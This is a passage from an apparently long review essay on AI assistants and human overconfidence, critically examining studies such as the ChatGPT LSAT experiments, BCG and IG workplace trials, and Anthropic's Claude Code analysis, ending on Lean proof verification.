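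People who worked alone in Study 2 overestimated their scores by as much as people who had ChatGPT, and were no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The headline of HIIT's news release about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, therefore goes beyond the evidence. In Study 1, the ChatGPT users showed a larger bias than Jansen's participants, but the two groups were separate samples tested at different times, and neither was offered money for accurate estimates. Study 2 is the better comparison, but it is imperfect because the team excluded 43 of the 250 people recruited to work without ChatGPT and only 5 of the 250 recruited to use it, mostly for finishing too quickly.

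The experiments show that ChatGPT's help didn't make people more realistic about their scores. High expectations may be part of the reason, since people in Study 1 predicted an average score of 16.0 before they started, but they can't be the whole reason. In Moore and Healy's formula, the final estimate lies between the score people expected and their gut feeling afterwards. The final estimate was 16.5, so the gut feeling must have been at least that high, which is at least 3.5 points above the real score.

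### Overrating ChatGPT or overrating oneself?

Fernandes and colleagues also asked the participants in Study 1 how well ChatGPT would have done on its own, and how well they would have done without it. The answers suggest that people mainly overrated ChatGPT. They thought it would have solved 17.7 of the problems by itself, when it averaged 13.7 over 100 attempts. (The answers vary so much that a few people must have entered numbers above 20, but two subgroups with little variation also gave averages of 17.7 and 18.0.)

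The people who used ChatGPT were much more modest about their own ability. They thought they would have solved 11.6 problems without it, the same as they had predicted before starting. That is about two points more than unaided people scored, but less than the 13.6 that unaided people in Study 2 estimated for themselves. So using ChatGPT for 40 minutes doesn't seem to have convinced them that they were good at logic.

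The participants overestimated how much ChatGPT had helped. They thought it had added about 4.9 points to their score, but the comparison with Jansen's participants suggests it added about 3.5. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found a similar mistake in three experiments with 2,691 people, who expected AI to save them more time and effort on simple tasks than it did.

The way people used ChatGPT may explain why they learned so little about its limits. According to HIIT, they rarely sent it more than one message per question. The paper reports 11,944 messages for 4,920 questions, about 2.4 each, but roughly three quarters were copies or near-copies of the question. When asked how they had used ChatGPT, 59% of participants described relying on it heavily, often pasting in the question and accepting the answer. Another 22% said they used it to check their own answers, and 13% described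 it as a partner. People who don't work on a problem themselves have no answer to compare with ChatGPT's, so they are unlikely to notice when it is wrong.

ChatGPT's own confidence wouldn't have helped much either. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) found that GPT-4o's stated confidence varied less with task difficulty than people's confidence does. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models, like people, are more overconfident on harder questions. A user who adopts the assistant's confidence will therefore tend to be most overconfident on hard questions.

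### The Dunning-Kruger effect

Fernandes and colleagues chose the LSAT problems because psychologists had used them to study the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the people who do worst on a test overestimate themselves most. In 1999, Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested students on logic, grammar and humour. On average, students in the bottom quarter did better than only 12% of their peers but thought they had done better than 62%. The best students slightly underestimated how they compared with others. Kruger and Dunning argued that people need the same skills to recognize a good answer as to produce one, so poor performers can't see how badly they are doing.

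Critics think much of this pattern is a statistical artefact. Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller argued in 2002 that it could arise because test scores depend partly on luck and most people think they are better than average. For example, suppose that everyone in a group has the same skill and would average 10 out of 20 over many tests. On one test, luck gives some of them 7 and others 13. If they all overrate themselves slightly and estimate 12, those who scored 7 have overestimated by 5 points, and those who scored 13 have underestimated by 1. This looks like the Dunning-Kruger effect, even though everyone in the group judges their own skill equally well.

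This kind of error is called regression to the mean. People with very low scores have usually had some bad luck, so their estimates will look too high even if they know their own ability. In 2020, Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski used methods designed to avoid this problem to compare 929 people's scores on an intelligence test with their estimates of their own intelligence. They found little sign that less intelligent people judged themselves less accurately.

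The Dunning-Kruger effect may still be partly real. Jansen and colleagues studied thousands of participants and concluded that low scorers really are worse at telling whether an answer is right. Katherine Burson and colleagues showed in 2006 that task difficulty also matters, since on hard tasks the best performers could be worse than the worst performers at judging how they ranked. An expert who has read about the effect therefore shouldn't assume that only less able people misjudge their own performance.

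### What it means that the effect vanished

Fernandes and colleagues report that the Dunning-Kruger effect disappeared among people who used ChatGPT. But if we divide the participants in Study 1 by score, the usual pattern is still there. The lowest-scoring group overestimated its performance by 4.5 points and the highest-scoring group by 1.7.

The claim depends on a statistical model that tries to separate luck and a shared bias from real differences in self-knowledge. The model gives each person a level of skill, and then assumes

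expected share of right answers = Φ(skill)

expected estimate of that share = Φ((skill + b) / σ)

where Φ is a curve that turns any number into a share between 0% and 100%. A skill of 0 gives 50%, a skill of 1 gives 84%, and a skill of −1 gives 16%. The bias b is the same for everyone in a group, and raises all their estimates when it is positive. The noise σ represents how little information people have about their own skill. If σ is 1, everyone's estimate reflects their skill plus the shared bias. If it is greater than 1, it pulls everyone's estimates towards 50%, so weak performers overestimate more and strong performers may underestimate. Fernandes and colleagues count this as the Dunning-Kruger effect.

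For Jansen's participants, b was 0.23 and σ was 1.78. With those values, someone who gets 16% right would be expected to estimate 33%, and someone who gets 84% right would be expected to estimate 76%. For the ChatGPT users in Study 1, b was 0.45 and σ was 1.01, so the same two people would be expected to estimate 29% and 92%, which are both too high. Study 2 gave similar results for σ, which was 1.53 without ChatGPT and 1.13 with it.

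Among ChatGPT users, luck and a shared bias are enough to explain why low scorers overestimated more. Critics say the same about much of the original effect. ChatGPT mostly made the scores more alike, which doesn't mean it helped weak performers judge themselves better. In Study 1, 136 of the 246 participants scored 14, 15 or 16. If most people copy most answers from the same assistant, the differences between their scores are a poor measure of differences in their own skill. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT may have made people equally skilled at the task while leaving them equally unaware of how they did.

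People who are good at logic ordinarily judge their own scores on a logic test more accurately than others do. Among people who used ChatGPT, though, even the best performers overestimated how well they had done. Being clever might therefore do little to protect an expert from overconfidence outside her field.

### People who say they know a lot about AI

Fernandes and colleagues measured AI literacy with a 31-item questionnaire covering technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use. In both studies, people who claimed more technical understanding overestimated their scores more when using AI, although they scored no higher.

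Technical understanding was weakly correlated with overestimation (0.21 in Study 1 and 0.20 in Study 2), accounting for about 4% of the variation. The correlation for critical appraisal was significant only in Study 2, and the correlation for practical use wasn't significant in either study.

Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, said in the news release that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". The experiments can't show that one causes the other, because they didn't teach anyone about AI. Participants also rated their own AI literacy, and people who rate themselves generously on one questionnaire will probably do so on another. Similarly, people who think they know a lot about finance claim to recognize invented financial terms. A test of AI knowledge might give a different result.

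The finding still gives technically trained people no reason to think they are immune. An engineer who knows how a language model works could easily overrate a legal argument it wrote for her, because that knowledge doesn't tell her whether the argument is sound.

### Separating the work from the person

Koch argues that it is too simple to say, as many people have, that AI strengthens the Dunning-Kruger effect. He proposes a model called "AI-mediated metacognitive decoupling", which distinguishes four things that usually rise and fall together: the work someone produces, how well they understand it, how good they think they are, and how well their confidence matches their competence. According to Koch, AI improves people's work much more than their understanding. People then judge themselves by the work, so their confidence becomes a worse guide to their competence, or at least no better.

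Koch built the model from other researchers' results and has no new data. The LSAT experiments are his central evidence, and they fit the model only in part. ChatGPT improved people's answers without making their estimates of their scores more realistic. But if people had judged themselves by those answers, they should also have raised their estimates of how well they would do alone, and those estimates didn't change. Koch also says the gap between people's estimates and their scores grows with AI, but the gap didn't grow in Study 2.

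Koch could fairly reply that the experiment asked people to consider their scores with and without ChatGPT separately. Hardly anyone asks a physicist to do that after she has written a convincing page on payroll taxes with ChatGPT's help. Her colleagues may praise it, and a month later she may remember the argument but forget how much of it was hers. Koch expects the problem to be worst when work is easy to judge superficially but the reasoning behind it is hard to inspect, which describes an economics paper better than a multiple-choice test. He also expects people to be less affected if they have other evidence of their competence, such as expertise or outside feedback, but people working outside their field usually have less of both.

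### Planning a dinner party with and without advice

Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, studied longer tasks by asking people to plan four events: a staff retreat, a recruitment event, a camping trip and a dinner party. Before and after planning each one, people rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI system on a seven-point scale.

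In the first experiment, 200 people could ask for advice, which GPT-4 had written beforehand so that everyone saw the same text. They asked for it 81% of the time. People were more likely to ask the more confidence they had in the AI system and the less they had in themselves. They often copied the advice, and 53% of the resulting plans were more than 80% similar to it by a measure of text overlap.

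The researchers secretly removed an important step from each piece of advice. Only 15% of the plans written with advice included that step, compared with 30% of those written without advice. People who read the advice apparently didn't consider what it left out, even though the most complete plan for each event earned a $10 bonus. Their plans covered more of an ideal answer overall (55% compared with 27%), but another GPT-4 program did the scoring and may have favoured long plans like the ones GPT-4 writes.

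Those who declined advice might have been better planners or just preferred to think for themselves. So in a second experiment the team randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice on the second and third events or none at all. The team removed more steps this time, and people with advice included 18% of the missing steps, compared with 25% without it. The plans of people with advice were again more complete overall. Someone could therefore be right to think that the advice had improved her plan but wrong to think that the plan contained everything important.

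There is only thin evidence for Colombatto and colleagues' conclusion that seeing the advice made people more confident in themselves. On average, people with and without advice were equally confident in themselves after planning. The groups differed only in that confidence before the task predicted confidence after it less strongly among people with advice, and that difference was barely significant (p = 0.042). People with advice who began with little confidence ended up somewhat more confident than similar people without it, and those who began with a lot ended up somewhat less confident, so it would be more accurate to say that advice made people's self-confidence more alike.

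Any change was also short-lived. When everyone planned the fourth event without help, people who had received advice were no more confident in themselves than the others. This is good news about trespassing, because it suggests that using an assistant doesn't leave people with an inflated view of their own ability. But these people had received advice only twice, and each event was different. We don't know whether discussing economics with an assistant every week for a year would make a physicist overconfident in her own ability to reason about it.

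Advice clearly raised people's confidence in the AI system. They saw a long, sensible list and credited the system for it, without noticing what was missing.

### When an assistant reduces overconfidence

*Metacognition in LLMs*, a review by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), cites the journal version of the LSAT experiments as showing that AI tools helped to reduce people's overconfidence, while sometimes making their self-assessments less precise. Liu and colleagues may have been thinking of the disappearance of the Dunning-Kruger effect, which they could reasonably describe as removing the extra overconfidence of weak performers, but the people in the experiments still overestimated their scores by nearly four points.

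The LSAT data do give some support to the more favourable view. When people in Study 2 rated their confidence in individual answers, those with ChatGPT were less overconfident than those without it. People with ChatGPT were about 85% confident on average and got 67% right, a gap of about 18 points. People without it were about 75% confident and got 49% right, a gap of about 27 points. These figures are approximate, and the scale ran from "unsure" to "certain", so a rating of 75 may not have meant a 75% chance of being right.

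The two measures give different results because people without ChatGPT averaged 75% confidence in their individual answers but estimated that only 68% of their answers were right. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues had reported in 1991 that people are often more realistic about a whole test than about each answer. For people with ChatGPT, both figures were about 85%. A researcher who asks only for total scores could therefore conclude that ChatGPT makes no difference, while one who asks only about individual answers could conclude that it helps.

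*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) provides stronger evidence. It compared novices who had access to language models with novices who didn't, as both groups worked on specialist questions. Those with access were more confident throughout and did better. Both groups were substantially overconfident, but the group with language models was better calibrated, particularly when people reported moderate or high confidence. Their situation is close to that of an outsider using an assistant, though they were novices, not experts from another field.

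People often know too little about a hard subject to realize how badly they are doing, which leaves plenty of room for an assistant to help. Suppose a novice working alone would get 20% of biology questions right and be 50% confident. If an assistant raises her accuracy to 60% and her confidence to 75%, her overconfidence falls from 30 points to 15. It falls because more of the answers she believes are true, even though she hasn't become any better at judging herself.

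An assistant that gives worse answers will have the opposite effect. This probably explains much of the disagreement between experiments, including those on film details and on puzzles with tempting wrong answers.

| Task | Accuracy without assistant | Accuracy with assistant | Overconfidence without assistant | Overconfidence with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film details (no payments) | 28% | 10% | 2 points | 66 points |
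| Puzzles | 46% | 51% | 20 points | 26 points |
| LSAT problems, Study 2 | 49% | 67% | 27 points | 18 points |

People became more confident with an assistant in all three experiments. They became more overconfident when the assistant lowered their accuracy or raised it only a little, and less overconfident when it raised their accuracy a lot. Three experiments with different tasks and slightly different measures of confidence can't establish a rule. But current assistants are much more accurate on questions like these than the assistants in the table, so similar experiments today would be more likely to find that an assistant reduces overconfidence.

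An overconfident expert could benefit even more than a novice. The invented expert from earlier gets 40% of the questions in another field right but is 84% confident. If she adopted the answers of an assistant that gets 80% right, and became 95% confident, her overconfidence would fall from 44 points to 15. But she would have to accept the assistant's answer when it contradicted her own. In a study of 249 people that Koch describes, those who overestimated their competence tended to rely too little on an AI system.

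The improvement would also apply only to questions she had asked the assistant. If someone raises a new point about payroll taxes over dinner, she has to answer from her own knowledge, and she may still be 84% confident when she has only a 40% chance of being right.

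## Professionals using AI for work outside their training

Someone who uses an AI assistant to do another profession's work may later have to explain or repeat that work without it. For *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues tested both situations in 2024 at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. They gave consultants data science problems that went beyond the skills their jobs required. The consultants were already experts in a field of their own, unlike most participants in the experiments on films and logic puzzles.

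### Consultants who tried data science

The trial began with 986 consultants, and 487 finished both of their assigned tasks. One randomly chosen group used ChatGPT, running GPT-4, after a 15-to-20-minute lesson on prompting it. The other group had a lesson on finding help through Google, the programming forum Stack Overflow and similar websites. To provide a benchmark, 44 of BCG's data scientists did the tasks without AI.

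Each consultant had 90 minutes for each of two tasks, which the team drew at random from three:

- Coding: write a program in Python to clean and combine two datasets, then use it to pick out the top five customers.
- Statistics: find the mistakes in an AI-style plan for predicting which couples will take out a mortgage, and interpret the output of such models.
- Prediction: use the results of past football matches to build a model that shows how predictable each match was.

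More than 60% of the consultants had never coded or knew only the basics. The team designed the tasks so that ChatGPT would be a useful guide but would give a wrong answer on its own. The table shows how far each group's average score fell below the data scientists' average.

| Task | With websites | With ChatGPT | Gain from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 points below | 14 points below | 49 points |
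| Statistics | 32 points below | 12 points below | 20 points |
| Prediction | 43 points below | 26 points below | 18 points |

(The paper also gives the last gain as 17 points, which fits the two averages better.)

These are large gains for people working outside their field. Wiles and colleagues say the ChatGPT group matched the data scientists at coding, because the remaining 14-point gap was not statistically significant. But only about 30 data scientists did that task, too few to rule out a real gap of that size.

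A high coding score also didn't mean that the program gave the right answer, because the score was the share of ten necessary steps that someone got right. Of the 167 people in the ChatGPT group who submitted code, only five named all five customers correctly, and nobody in the other group did. Many who failed may have run out of time, and they would have known that their work was unfinished. But someone who finished and got a plausible list had no easy way to tell that it was wrong.

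With ChatGPT, consultants who already knew how to code came closest to the data scientists, scoring only 5 points lower on both coding and statistics. Beginners gained at least as much from ChatGPT on those tasks, but they started further behind.

Six of the eight authors were current or former BCG employees, one worked for OpenAI, and Emma Wiles was a paid consultant for BCG during the trial. OpenAI staff also helped create the tasks, and choosing problems on which ChatGPT gives good guidance probably increased the gains. However, the team preregistered its plans and reported some findings that neither company would want to publicize.

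### Tested without ChatGPT

One of those findings came from five technical questions that everyone answered afterwards without ChatGPT. Neither group did consistently better on them. About 35% of each group correctly answered a question about filtering rows of data in Python, even though the ChatGPT group had just done far better on a Python task.

This doesn't show that ChatGPT stopped anyone from learning. Consultants who had done the coding task using websites did no better on the Python question than consultants who hadn't done the task. People apparently learned little from an hour and a half of work under time pressure, with or without ChatGPT. BizTechReports' *Generative AI Instantly Elevates the Aptitude of Knowledge Workers* points out that nobody had told the participants they would be tested, and that people would probably learn if they repeated the work and intended to learn from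 it.

A consultant in the ChatGPT group therefore had good reason to think she could do more data science with ChatGPT, but no reason to think she had learned any.

### Confidence in ChatGPT

The researchers also asked the consultants how likely GPT-4 was to solve seven small problems. It could usually solve three of them, such as making a web page with a rotating flag. It almost never solved the other four, which included choosing the best move in noughts and crosses and splitting a $10 bill between people who had ordered different things.

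Both groups had been about equally confident in GPT-4 before the trial. Wiles and colleagues expected that people who used it would become better at predicting what it could do, but they became worse. For each of the four problems that GPT-4 couldn't solve, the ChatGPT group rated its chances of success 5 to 10 points higher than the other group.

The paper's figures imply that people who had used websites put GPT-4's chance of solving a problem at about 74% on average for the problems it could solve and 70% for the ones it couldn't. People who had used ChatGPT put it at about 77% for both. So after up to three hours of using ChatGPT, this second group showed no ability to tell the two kinds of problem apart.

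Their mistake is understandable, since anyone who has watched a program write Python would expect it to handle noughts and crosses. The lesson on prompting may also have raised their expectations, and the trial can't separate the lesson's effect from the effect of using ChatGPT.

These ratings measure the consultants' confidence in the tool, not in themselves. A consultant could overrate GPT-4 and still judge her own grasp of statistics realistically. The trial therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT made professionals overconfident in their ability to do another profession's work.

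Trusting GPT-4 too much also didn't stop people from benefiting from it. Before the trial, 80% of consultants thought it could solve at least three of five problems it couldn't. Wiles and colleagues compared the gains of the most overconfident consultants with everyone else's. (The paper sometimes defines the overconfident group as people who were wrong about at least four of the five problems, and sometimes as people who were wrong about at least three.) ChatGPT raised the overconfident group's scores by about 47 points in coding, 16 in statistics and 13 in prediction. The others gained 51, 25 and 21 points.

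Only the difference on the statistics task came close to statistical significance. In that task, people had to find mistakes in an AI-style plan, so misplaced trust should do the most harm there, but one marginal result is weak evidence.

### Software developers who wrote about investing

In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) asked whether AI helps people less the further they are from the field they are entering. They studied 78 employees of IG, a British online trading company. Twelve were web analysts, who regularly wrote investing articles for the company's website, 26 were marketing specialists, and 40 were technology specialists, such as software developers and data scientists (Rand, 2026, *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*).

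Every participant planned an article and then wrote it. The researchers randomly chose who could use IG's own AI tool. Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) gives the average scores from IG executives, who used a scale of 1 to 5.

| Group | Planning without AI | Planning with AI | Writing with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
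| Technology specialists | 3.02 | 4.05 | about 3.4 |

With AI, all three groups planned articles about equally well, and the marketing specialists wrote almost as well as the web analysts. But the technology specialists' articles scored about 3.4 whether or not they used AI. Vendraminelli and colleagues use the term "GenAI wall" for the point at which AI can no longer meaningfully narrow the gap between outsiders and specialists.

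AI still cut the average time to write an article across the three groups from 87 minutes to 22, so a developer could produce an equally mediocre article much faster.

The evidence for the wall may be weak because the groups were small. If half of the web analysts used AI, each of their averages comes from about six people. The executives also judged the articles by IG's standards of clarity and writing, not by whether the claims about investing were true, so a developer's article could have been more accurate than an analyst's and still received a lower score.

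Accounts differ on what the technology specialists did with the AI's suggestions. According to Harvard Business Review, many of them copied and pasted the text because they couldn't judge how to adjust it. Candelon and Bojinov (2026), in *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'*, say that they often made the text worse by cutting marketing language whose purpose they didn't recognize, removing invitations to take the next step, and making articles too short to rank well in search engines. Bojinov was one of the researchers, so his account carries some weight, and different participants may well have done different things.

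To find out which mattered more, the executives could have scored the AI's unedited articles. If those had also scored about 3.4, that would have shown that the technology specialists added nothing. A score of 3.9 would have shown that the specialists' changes made the articles worse.

Two of the data scientists Candelon and Bojinov quote seem to have had quite different attitudes. One admitted that he "didn't fully understand" what the AI was doing and said, "I added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'" He doesn't sound overconfident, though his article may have been poor. The other removed large parts of the AI's text because he preferred articles that were "clear and direct". He was applying a good rule for technical documents to writing with a different purpose, which is much closer to trespassing. He might reply that IG's readers would prefer his version, and the experiment didn't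 include their opinions.

### A hard case in the consultants' own profession

An earlier trial at BCG is evidence that AI can be unsafe even for people who stay in their own field, although the IG experiment might suggest otherwise. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, which first appeared in 2023, describes how 758 consultants did tasks that resembled their normal work, with or without GPT-4. The "jagged frontier" is the uneven boundary between what AI can and can't do. AI may do one task well and another badly even if a consultant thinks they are equally hard.

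About half of the consultants planned a new shoe for a neglected market. GPT-4 could do this well, and using it raised the average quality of their work from 4.4 to between 5.7 and 5.9 out of 10. Design students with experience of footwear marked the same work and found even larger gains. This makes it less likely that the original markers, who were business students, gave higher marks only because the writing was fluent.

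The other consultants had to advise an imaginary company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but the interviews held details that changed the answer. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 would get the case wrong when given the instructions and the material.

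*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports that consultants without AI recommended the right brand 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those with GPT-4 and 60% for those with GPT-4 and training in how to prompt it. The lower accuracy in the trained group might reflect greater trust in GPT-4 after the training, but the difference between the two AI groups was only marginally significant.

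The consultants who followed the AI's errors had the skills to solve the case. It was of a type that BCG uses in job interviews, and their colleagues did well on it without AI. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation from Brookings, a research institute, that the consultants lacked the expertise to detect the errors. People can fail to use their expertise when a machine has already given them an answer, as with the ophthalmologists who received wrong diagnoses.

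Other graders, who didn't know which brand was right, scored each recommendation for clarity, coherence and persuasiveness. GPT-4 raised these scores for wrong recommendations as well as right ones. By the paper's estimates, a wrong recommendation that a consultant wrote with GPT-4 would score roughly 7 out of 10, compared with about 6 for a right one written without it. A client who judged recommendations by how well they were argued would often have chosen a wrong one.

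The two BCG trials seem to contradict each other. Both used problems that GPT-4 couldn't solve alone, yet it helped consultants working outside their field and harmed those working within it. One likely reason is that, without ChatGPT, the consultants outside their field already performed far worse than the data scientists and couldn't do much worse, while those working on the brand case were right most of the time.

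Another likely reason is that some mistakes are easier to notice than others. A program often stops with an error message when part of it is wrong, so even a beginner knows to ask ChatGPT for a correction. A consultant who recommends the wrong brand gets no such message. This would also help explain why ChatGPT's largest benefit was in coding, although the trials weren't designed to test that explanation.

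To judge how far to trust an assistant, a professional needs to know whether the work is in her own field, how well she would do it without the assistant, and whether she would notice the assistant's mistakes.

### Taking on other people's work

Participants in these trials worked on assigned problems, but other studies have looked at whether professionals choose to do unfamiliar work when AI is available. Willison (2026) describes early findings by Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, who followed a 200-employee technology company from April to December 2025. According to TechRound, the company's product managers and designers began writing code, and its researchers took on engineering tasks. Many employees described "just trying things" with the AI, and these small experiments gradually became part of their jobs.

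Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?* adds that the company's engineers ended up correcting and guiding their colleagues' AI-assisted coding. So these colleagues needed help, but they had specialists nearby to provide it, unlike a physicist who writes about economics at home.

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about their use of its AI model, Claude, and interviewed 53 of them. Those surveyed estimated that they wouldn't otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude. Some of this was routine work that had never been worth the time, but many employees said they were completing work outside their expertise. These employees probably use AI more skillfully and enthusiastically than most professionals.

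In the interviews, people credited such work differently. One engineer, who normally worked on the parts of a program that users don't see, built a complex interface with Claude. When surprised designers asked whether he or she had made it, the engineer replied, "Claude did this - I just prompted it." Another said, "I can very capably work on front-end," meaning the part that users see. The second engineer may have learned a lot from using Claude, or may have been describing what he or she could do with Claude's help, and we can't tell which from a survey.

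A security engineer told Anthropic that Claude had once proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way". Seeing the problem took experience, so someone new to security might have happily accepted the solution.

System administrators, who keep organizations' computers running, gave a similar account in *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (2026). They said AI made more advanced tasks easier to attempt, but one estimated that it completes "60 to 70%" of a task and said the remaining adjustments require expertise. The paper warns that people who move straight to checking AI's work may miss the practice that would teach them how to check it.

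Researchers who took part in the study by Hayati and colleagues also found AI more useful outside their main field. A specialist in operations management learned little from it about her own subject, but said it was "also educating me" in labour economics. Another participant used it to find unfamiliar concepts in language processing that they could then look up. Both are sensible ways to start learning a field, and neither involves a confident judgment. Such researchers' first papers in the new field may still not succeed, because scientists' work usually does less well when they change subject.

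People may also make larger commitments, such as starting a business. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review, cites research by Cao and Bhatia, who found that AI increased business creation most among people without management experience or an advanced business education. These founders might have held back before because they knew what they lacked. They were right to go ahead if AI gave them good advice, but they could lose their savings if it only made a weak plan look professional.

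This evidence and OpenAI's survey of its business customers make it fairly clear that some people attempt more unfamiliar work when they have AI. The evidence comes mostly from technology companies and people who chose to use AI, so it doesn't show how common this is among professionals in general. Attempting more can also reflect good judgment, because people who gain a useful tool should try things they couldn't do before.

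### Challenging professionals

People also use AI to question what specialists tell them. TechRadar's *AI is making people less confident in professionals* reports a survey of 15,428 adults that Use.AI, an AI company, published in August 2026. 64% said they were more confident challenging professional advice after checking it with AI, and 53% used AI to check information from experts before deciding whether to agree. Nearly half said professional credentials no longer carried the same weight.

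An AI company has an interest in showing that AI changes how people behave. People who feel more confident don't necessarily challenge anyone. The survey also covered adults in general, so it can't show whether an engineer is more likely than a shop assistant to overrule a doctor, which is the comparison that matters for epistemic trespassing.

Ihor Herasymov, one of Use.AI's founders, told TechRadar that "AI has democratized confidence faster than it has democratised knowledge". The survey supports only the first half of that claim, because it measured confidence and not accuracy. A patient might ask an assistant about a new prescription and learn that it can interact badly with a medicine she already takes. She should raise this with her doctor and feel more confident doing so. But she would be overconfident if she stopped taking the medicine because of that answer, without considering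 that the doctor might have already allowed for the interaction.

In the survey, 70% of people aged 18 to 34 were more comfortable asking questions that challenged professional advice after checking with a chatbot, compared with 49% of people over 45. Younger people might trust AI more, or they might have been less comfortable questioning professionals to begin with and so had more to gain.

### How sure were they of their own work?

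None of the three trials reports how confident professionals were in their own work. Wiles and colleagues measured confidence in GPT-4, the IG experiment measured quality and time, and the jagged frontier trial measured correctness, time and persuasiveness. Use.AI asked about confidence but not accuracy. These results therefore can't be used to calculate overconfidence.

In the first BCG trial, a consultant who assumed that her code was as good as a data scientist's would have been 14 points too optimistic on average if she had used ChatGPT, and 63 points too optimistic if she had used websites. But after struggling with Python for 90 minutes, the consultant who had used websites would have been much less likely to assume this. So ChatGPT would have made the belief more tempting, but also much closer to the truth.

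Researchers could measure the effect directly in a similar trial. They could ask each consultant to estimate her score with ChatGPT and predict how she would do on a similar task without it, then remove ChatGPT and test the prediction. In the experiment with law school problems, people who had used ChatGPT for 40 minutes didn't raise their estimates of how well they would do alone. Consultants who had just produced a working program might raise theirs, since a program is more impressive than a list of multiple-choice answers.

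Including people with no relevant expertise would also help. If consultants overestimated their performance by 20 points and equally able people with no professional standing did so by 10, expertise would look like part of the problem. The existing trials compare professionals who use AI with those who don't, or with specialists, so they can't show whether being an expert in another field makes someone more or less realistic about their own performance.

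### Newer models

The three trials used AI from 2023 and 2024. Current assistants can solve much harder problems than BCG's brand case, and they can now split a bill correctly. The consultants who had used ChatGPT gave GPT-4 about an 80% chance of splitting the bill correctly, an estimate that would be too low for current assistants. The sizes of the gains and losses in these trials are therefore a poor guide to what would happen today. Candelon and Bojinov expect the GenAI wall to move as AI improves.

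Better AI also changes what an outsider can contribute. Wiles and colleagues chose tasks that ChatGPT couldn't complete alone, so consultants had to add something of their own. When an assistant can do the whole task, an outsider may match a specialist by accepting its work unchanged, and editing may only make it worse. For example, the data scientist who cut the marketing language would do more harm with a better tool, because he would start from a better article.

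The finding that consultants learned almost nothing is more likely to hold. People who leave more of the work to an assistant get less practice, unless they deliberately use it to learn. A consultant with a current model might produce better data science work than those in the trial but be just as unable to answer questions about it in a meeting.

Some evidence from newer models suggests that knowledge of the subject still matters. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming tool, from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude rated how much the user in each session seemed to know about the task and judged whether the session had succeeded. Anthropic counted a success as verified if there was a firm sign of it, such as a program passing its tests.

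After adjusting for the type and value of the work, Anthropic found verified success in 15% of sessions with novices, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions with intermediate or more advanced users. When something went wrong, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, while the other groups did so 5% to 7% of the time. This suggests that novices often notice that they are failing.

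One weakness of these figures is that Claude judged both expertise and success from the same conversation. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user, so someone whose session went smoothly might have looked more expert. A user's statement that the work had succeeded could also count as verification, so an overconfident user who thanked Claude for a faulty program might appear in the data as a success.

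A person's occupation mattered less than knowledge of the task. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had verified success 34% of the time, and people in other jobs 29%. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but can tell Claude exactly which rules a program for reconciling accounts must follow, and who notices when it mishandles an unusual case. By Ballantyne's definition of a field, she is an expert on whether the accounts are right but an outsider on whether the code is sound. She can be confident in the totals she has checked, but she has much less reason to be sure that the program will still work if the data format changes.

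## Checks and designs that bring confidence closer to accuracy

Most people who take an assistant's answer outside their field have nothing to compare it with, unlike an accountant who can trust her totals because she knows what they should be. In mathematics, however, a computer can now do much of the checking for them.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents it as an answer to a "trust bottleneck": no mathematician can personally verify every result she relies on. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In theory a person could do this by hand, but there are so many steps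 that in practice it takes a computer.

A small program called the kernel checks the proofs. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), a set of notes from a lecture at MIT, describes the kernel as the trusted part of the system and the proofs as untrusted. The kernel applies the same rules whether a proof comes from a professor, a teenager or an AI model.

An outsider who runs an assistant's proof through Lean will catch practically every gap in the logic, even if she doesn't understand any of the proof, though Lean's developers did have to fix a bug in its kernel in 2026. She also no longer needs to know how to write in Lean. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now use it to verify their own results.

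But Lean confirms only the statement in the code, which may not be the one the outsider cares about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives an attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The code says that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3,

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

The statement looks right but is false, because natural numbers in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will never accept a proof of it.

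A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, and Lean would accept a short proof that didn't establish Fermat's Last Theorem.

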